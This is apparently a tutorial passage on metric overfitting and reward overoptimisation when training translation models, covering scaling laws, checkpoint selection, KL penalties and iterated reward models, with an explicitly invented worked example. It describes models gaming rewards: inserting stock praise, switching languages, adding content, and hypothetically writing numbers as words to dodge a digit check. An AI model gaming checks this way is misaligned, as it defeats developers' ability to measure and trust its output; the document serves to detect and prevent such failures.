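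Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between readers. A lawyer may want a translation that stays close to the source, and a magazine editor may prefer a freer one. Bilingual experts are the right people to check whether the translation keeps the meaning, but its intended readers can better judge whether a new style is an improvement.

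## Deciding what to do with the model

By this stage the developer has scores from the target and held-out metrics, measurements of the text, and human preferences. These often conflict. The developer can release the optimised model, keep the base model, go back to an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), or retrain with a different reward.

### Reading the results together

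A rise or fall in a surface measure, such as length or the share of passives, is not good or bad in itself. In the table, "up or down" means only that the measure changed clearly more than it did in a control run.

| Target metric | Held-out metrics | Surface measures | Human preference | Likeliest reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | flat | up | the text improved | release the model |
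| up | up | up or down | up | the text improved and its style changed | release it if the intended readers accept the style |
| up | flat or down | up or down | flat | different wording, harmless on average | count serious errors, then decide on style |
| up | flat | flat | flat | the gain is too small to matter | keep the base model |
| up | up | any | down | the metrics share an error | try an earlier checkpoint and replace the held-out metrics |
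| up | down | up or down | down | metric overfitting | try an earlier checkpoint or retrain |

Human preference counts as flat only if the confidence interval excludes any preference large enough to matter. A rise in serious errors overrides the decision in every row.

In this invented example, a developer trains an English-to-German news translator on COMETKiwi for 1,600 steps. COMETKiwi rises from 78.0 to 82.5, chrF falls by three points, and an unrelated language-model judge gives both versions about the same score. The share of outputs with a passive rises from 40% to 53%. Raters prefer the optimised model in 53% of 784 untied comparisons, which is inconclusive.

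These results are closest to the row for different wording, where the next step is to count serious errors. The base model gets a number wrong in 10 of 500 translations, and the optimised model in 30. Training introduced 24 of these errors and removed 4. McNemar's statistic is $(24-4)^2/28$, or 14.3, and chance alone would produce a value this large about once in 6,000 tests. A news publisher could not accept three times as many wrong numbers in exchange for a doubtful gain in preference, so the developer should look at the earlier checkpoints.

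### Where the true reward peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a developer can optimise before quality starts to fall. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and tracked the large model's score, which they call the gold score.

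They describe the gain in gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the base model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ reflects how much true reward the early optimisation brings, and $\beta$ how quickly the reward model's errors erode it. Setting each derivative to zero gives the peak:

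$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \quad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

$$\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \quad R^* = \beta d^*$$

The whole gain is gone at twice the peak distance with best-of-n, and at $e$ (about 2.7) times the peak distance with reinforcement learning. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25 for best-of-n, the peak is at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples per input.

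The reinforcement learning curve also shows how much of the gain is lost by stopping too early or too late. At $x$ times the peak distance, the remaining share of the best gain is $x(1 - \log x)$. Stopping at half the peak distance keeps 85% of the gain, and going to twice the peak distance keeps 61%. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Training for half the ideal time therefore loses much less of the gain than training for twice the ideal time.

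Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. They warn that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence than best-of-n to have the same effect.

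Later work has confirmed the rise and fall in quality but not the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, which Gao and colleagues used only for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula.

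The 2022 study found that more preference data helped but gave no clear rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They then prove that, with $M$ preference comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain cannot exceed

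$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm if $p$ is not tiny. The developer can then afford about twice the KL divergence, but the largest possible gain rises only by a factor of about 1.4.

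Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. For their smallest trained reward model, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 99.0% for plain $\log M$ and only 80.3% for the square root of $M$. The slow growth is well supported, but the exact formula is less certain. They selected or reweighted samples from an unchanged model, so the result still needs testing with reinforcement learning.

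None of these studies used people to measure the true reward, although Stiennon and colleagues' human judges saw quality decline when best-of-n went too far. BLEU has no training comparisons, and COMET is trained on ratings of single translations, so the developer can't look up the right stopping distance for either metric and has to find it by testing checkpoints.

### Choosing a checkpoint

The target metric cannot show which checkpoint is best, because it usually keeps rising after quality has started to fall. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the score used for training eventually grew about linearly with $d$, while the gold score peaked and declined. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest target score would usually mean choosing the last one, however overfitted it was.

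The developer of the invented translator saved a checkpoint every 400 steps and had people compare each one with the base model, again with 784 untied comparisons:

| Steps | $d$ | COMETKiwi | Preferred to the base model | Wrong numbers, in 500 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 78.0 | – | 10 |
| 400 | 1 | 79.9 | 54% | 11 |
| 800 | 2 | 81.2 | 55% | 13 |
| 1,200 | 3 | 82.0 | 54% | 21 |
| 1,600 | 4 | 82.5 | 53% | 30 |

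The preferences follow the reinforcement learning curve with a peak at $d = 2$, but the developer could not know that from these data. Each percentage has a margin of 3.5 points, so the developer cannot use the human test to rank the checkpoints. The test does show that the models at 400 and 800 steps are both better than the base model, and neither makes clearly more errors with numbers. The developer could reasonably choose either, but the checkpoint at 400 steps is the cautious choice because it has moved less from the base model and so is less likely to have picked up faults that nobody has measured.

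In practice, four full human tests cost too much. Held-out metrics and error counts can narrow the choice to two or three checkpoints, which people can then compare. Metrics used to choose checkpoints are no longer held out, so the final evaluation needs a different metric.

The final human test also needs new inputs, because the best of several results is partly luck. If four checkpoints each had a true preference rate of 55% and were tested independently, the highest of the four results would average about 57%.

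### What a KL penalty can do

If no checkpoint is good enough, the developer has to retrain. A KL penalty is the usual first remedy, and Ramamurthy and colleagues measured its effect in their film review experiment. The generator was GPT-2, a small language model, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. The developer sets a target for the KL divergence. The program raises the penalty's weight by up to 4% per update when the divergence is above the target and lowers the weight when it is below.

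| KL target | Sentiment score | Perplexity | Different word pairs, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 0.489 | 32.2 | 0.294 |
| 0.02 | 0.546 | 33.1 | 0.297 |
| 0.05 | 0.594 | 33.8 | 0.286 |
| 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 | 0.278 |
| no penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 0.197 |

Without the penalty, the model added phrases like "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the review was about. The penalty prevented most of the damage to fluency and variety but also removed about two thirds of the gain in sentiment. Human raters also found the text more coherent with the penalty (an average of 3.46, compared with 3.16 without it) but less positive (3.58, compared with 4.36).

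A penalty may do no more than stop the model earlier. When Gao and colleagues varied its weight, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, so a penalised model was no better than an unpenalised one at the same distance. They caution that this may depend heavily on the training settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.1-8B, where overfitting, as measured by a stronger judge, was much the same at all the penalty weights tried, from 0.001 to 0.1.

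*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a penalty limits the harm a faulty reward can do but does not correct the reward. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, for example, a weak penalty did not stop the translation model from switching to the wrong language.

Two alternatives use the same idea more flexibly. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), researchers stopped training when a detector found signs of overfitting. This worked better than a KL penalty, according to GPT-4's judgements. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that periodically replacing the base model in the penalty with the current model beat both a fixed penalty and one that weakened over time. With this method, the model can drift a long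 way from the original in small steps, so the developer still needs to measure that distance.

A penalty also makes sense only if the base model is worth staying close to. Ramamurthy and colleagues tested a model on CommonGen, a task of writing sentences from lists of concepts. The base model was poor at it, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty taught the model to repeat its input. Training it on example sentences first, and measuring KL divergence from that version, solved the problem.

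### Adding likelihood training

The CommonGen experiment also shows how much likelihood training can contribute. Reinforcement learning on METEOR, applied to the raw model, reached a METEOR score of only 0.220, even though the reward subtracted a point for copying phrases from the prompt. Likelihood training alone reached 0.321, and adding reinforcement learning afterwards raised the score to 0.327. This combination usually gave the best automatic scores across the library's tasks, but human raters did not find it better than likelihood training alone on CommonGen.

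A developer can also keep a likelihood term in the objective throughout training, as Paulus and colleagues did to keep their summaries readable. Either approach requires good example texts, pushes the model towards the style of those texts, and can damage skills they do not cover. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, likelihood training on Chinese–English translation lowered English-to-German BLEU from 27.2 to 22.2.

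### Adding terms to the reward

If the developer can identify the fault, a more direct remedy is to add a term to the objective that targets it. Feng and colleagues summed BLEU and COMETKiwi, which kept the wording closer to the reference. Liu and colleagues used language and alignment checks, which removed wrong-language output and invented content.

Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes a four-part reward for a translation model covering 33 languages. XCOMET and a language model using GEMBA-style prompts score the overall quality. The third part measures how many of the reference translation's technical terms and other key words appear in the output, because XCOMET may give them too little weight. The researchers added the fourth, a repetition penalty, after noticing that models tended to repeat themselves late in training, which could make training collapse. Tencent's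 description of the reward gives no figures for the effect of the penalty alone.

Extra reward terms, such as a repetition penalty, do not correct errors that the main metrics share, so they cannot prevent those errors from inflating scores. Tencent cites first place in 30 of 31 WMT25 language pairs as evidence of its models' quality. That result matches the automatic ranking of Shy-hunyuan-MT, which the organisers suspected was inflated because the system was trained with XCOMET and GEMBA as rewards.

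A correction can also fail to fix the problem it targets. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* added a length correction to the training objective. This changed the trade-off between KL divergence and GPT-4's preferences, but did not reduce overfitting and may have made it worse.

Another option is to replace the metric. Ramamurthy and colleagues collected human preferences for a modest set of 417 pairs of CommonGen sentences, trained a reward model on them, and used it instead of METEOR. In a new test, people preferred the resulting sentences in 682 cases and those from the model trained with METEOR in 587, which is a small gain.

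### Updating the reward during training

Updating a learned reward on the generator's new outputs is a direct remedy for covariate shift. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RIVAL* on translations of informal Chinese video subtitles.

They first trained a reward model to tell GPT-4o's translations from those of Qwen2.5-7B, which it did with 99.5% accuracy. When they trained Qwen with this reward model held fixed, the reward kept rising, but Qwen's translations, as judged by GPT-4o, first moved closer to GPT-4o's in quality and then fell further behind. Qwen had learned to add content that was not in the source.

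RIVAL alternates between training the two models. After each round of reinforcement learning, the researchers collect Qwen's new translations, mix in some from earlier rounds, and retrain the reward model to distinguish these from the strong translations. In a second version, the reward model also predicts BLEU. The table shows results on standard translation data, with Qwen trained only on Chinese–English pairs.

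| Training | English–Chinese BLEU | English–Chinese COMETKiwi | English–German BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5 | 65.4 | 27.2 |
| Likelihood | 38.8 | 71.4 | 22.2 |
| First reward | 33.3 | 69.6 | 25.2 |
| After one update | 31.7 | 70.8 | 24.7 |
| After two updates | 30.1 | 71.9 | 24.0 |
| First reward, with BLEU | 34.8 | 69.1 | 26.4 |
| After one update, with BLEU | 38.6 | 69.7 | 25.7 |
| After two updates, with BLEU | 39.4 | 72.6 | 25.3 |

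BLEU and COMETKiwi both rose when the reward included the BLEU prediction, whereas without it BLEU fell with each update and only COMETKiwi rose. The gain in BLEU is weak evidence of improvement because BLEU was now part of the reward. The gain in COMETKiwi, which was not part of the reward, is stronger evidence. Performance on German still fell, though less than after likelihood training.

More updates did not always help. On the subtitles, GPT-4o's average rating on a scale from 1 to 4 was 3.13 for the original Qwen model, 3.46 after likelihood training, 3.68 after one update and 3.53 after two. COMETKiwi scores kept rising slightly, so a developer choosing by them would have taken the model GPT-4o rated lower. GPT-4o also wrote the strong translations, so it may favour text like its own, although Li and colleagues found that its ratings agreed well with those of three human annotators.

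The reward model takes the most compute. It had 72 billion parameters, ten times as many as the translator, and Li and colleagues had to retrain it on 64 processors in every round.

Gao and colleagues' curve predicts diminishing returns from this approach. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$ with a fresh reward model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k$$

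At a fixed total distance, the second round adds $0.69\beta d$, the third $0.41\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\beta d$.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found a similar pattern with small models and a larger reward model as the judge. Over four rounds, overfitting shrank but did not disappear, and most methods gained little after the third. Training each new reward model on the preference data from all rounds so far worked best, though it took more compute each round. Restarting the generator from its original version each round was the most reliable, because a generator that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overfitting.

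This remedy works only for rewards with trainable parameters. BLEU has none, so a developer who uses it can change only the references or the other terms in the reward.

### Keeping some checks out of the reward

Every measure that the developer adds to the reward becomes a target, so it stops being an independent check. Suppose $q$ is how repetitive readers find a text, and $g$ is the share of repeated three-word sequences. The developer subtracts $w$ times $g$ from the metric $R$. By the covariance rule, the averages now change at the rates

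$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}_\lambda[g] = \text{Cov}_\lambda(g,R) - w\,\text{Var}_\lambda(g), \qquad \frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}_\lambda[q] = \text{Cov}_\lambda(q,R) - w\,\text{Cov}_\lambda(q,g)$$

Suppose that $g$ and $q$ each have variance 1 and covariance 0.3 with the metric, and that their correlation is 0.5. With $w = 0.3$, the measured repetition stops rising, because 0.3 − 0.3 × 1 is zero. The repetition readers notice still grows at a rate of 0.15, half its rate without the penalty. The generator might, for example, make the same point several times in different words. A developer who checks only repeated sequences would conclude that the penalty had solved the problem.

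Before retraining, the developer should therefore set aside, for each important fault, at least one check that works differently from the one in the reward. If the reward penalises repeated word sequences, readers can judge whether the text repeats its ideas. If the reward includes a language identifier, a bilingual reader can look for mixed languages, which the identifier in Liu and colleagues' reward often missed.

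A check can become less reliable with repeated use, even if it is never part of the reward. If a faulty model has a 10% chance of passing and the developer keeps retraining until one passes, the chance that at least one of five faulty models passes is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%, assuming the results are independent. Using new test inputs for the final evaluation reduces this risk.

The developer of the hypothetical translator might retrain it with a penalty for digits that do not match the source. Wrong digits would probably become rarer, but if the program that checks digits ignores translations without any, the model could avoid the penalty by writing numbers as words. Before release, a bilingual reader should therefore compare the quantities in the source and translation, using articles that were not used for training or for choosing the checkpoint.
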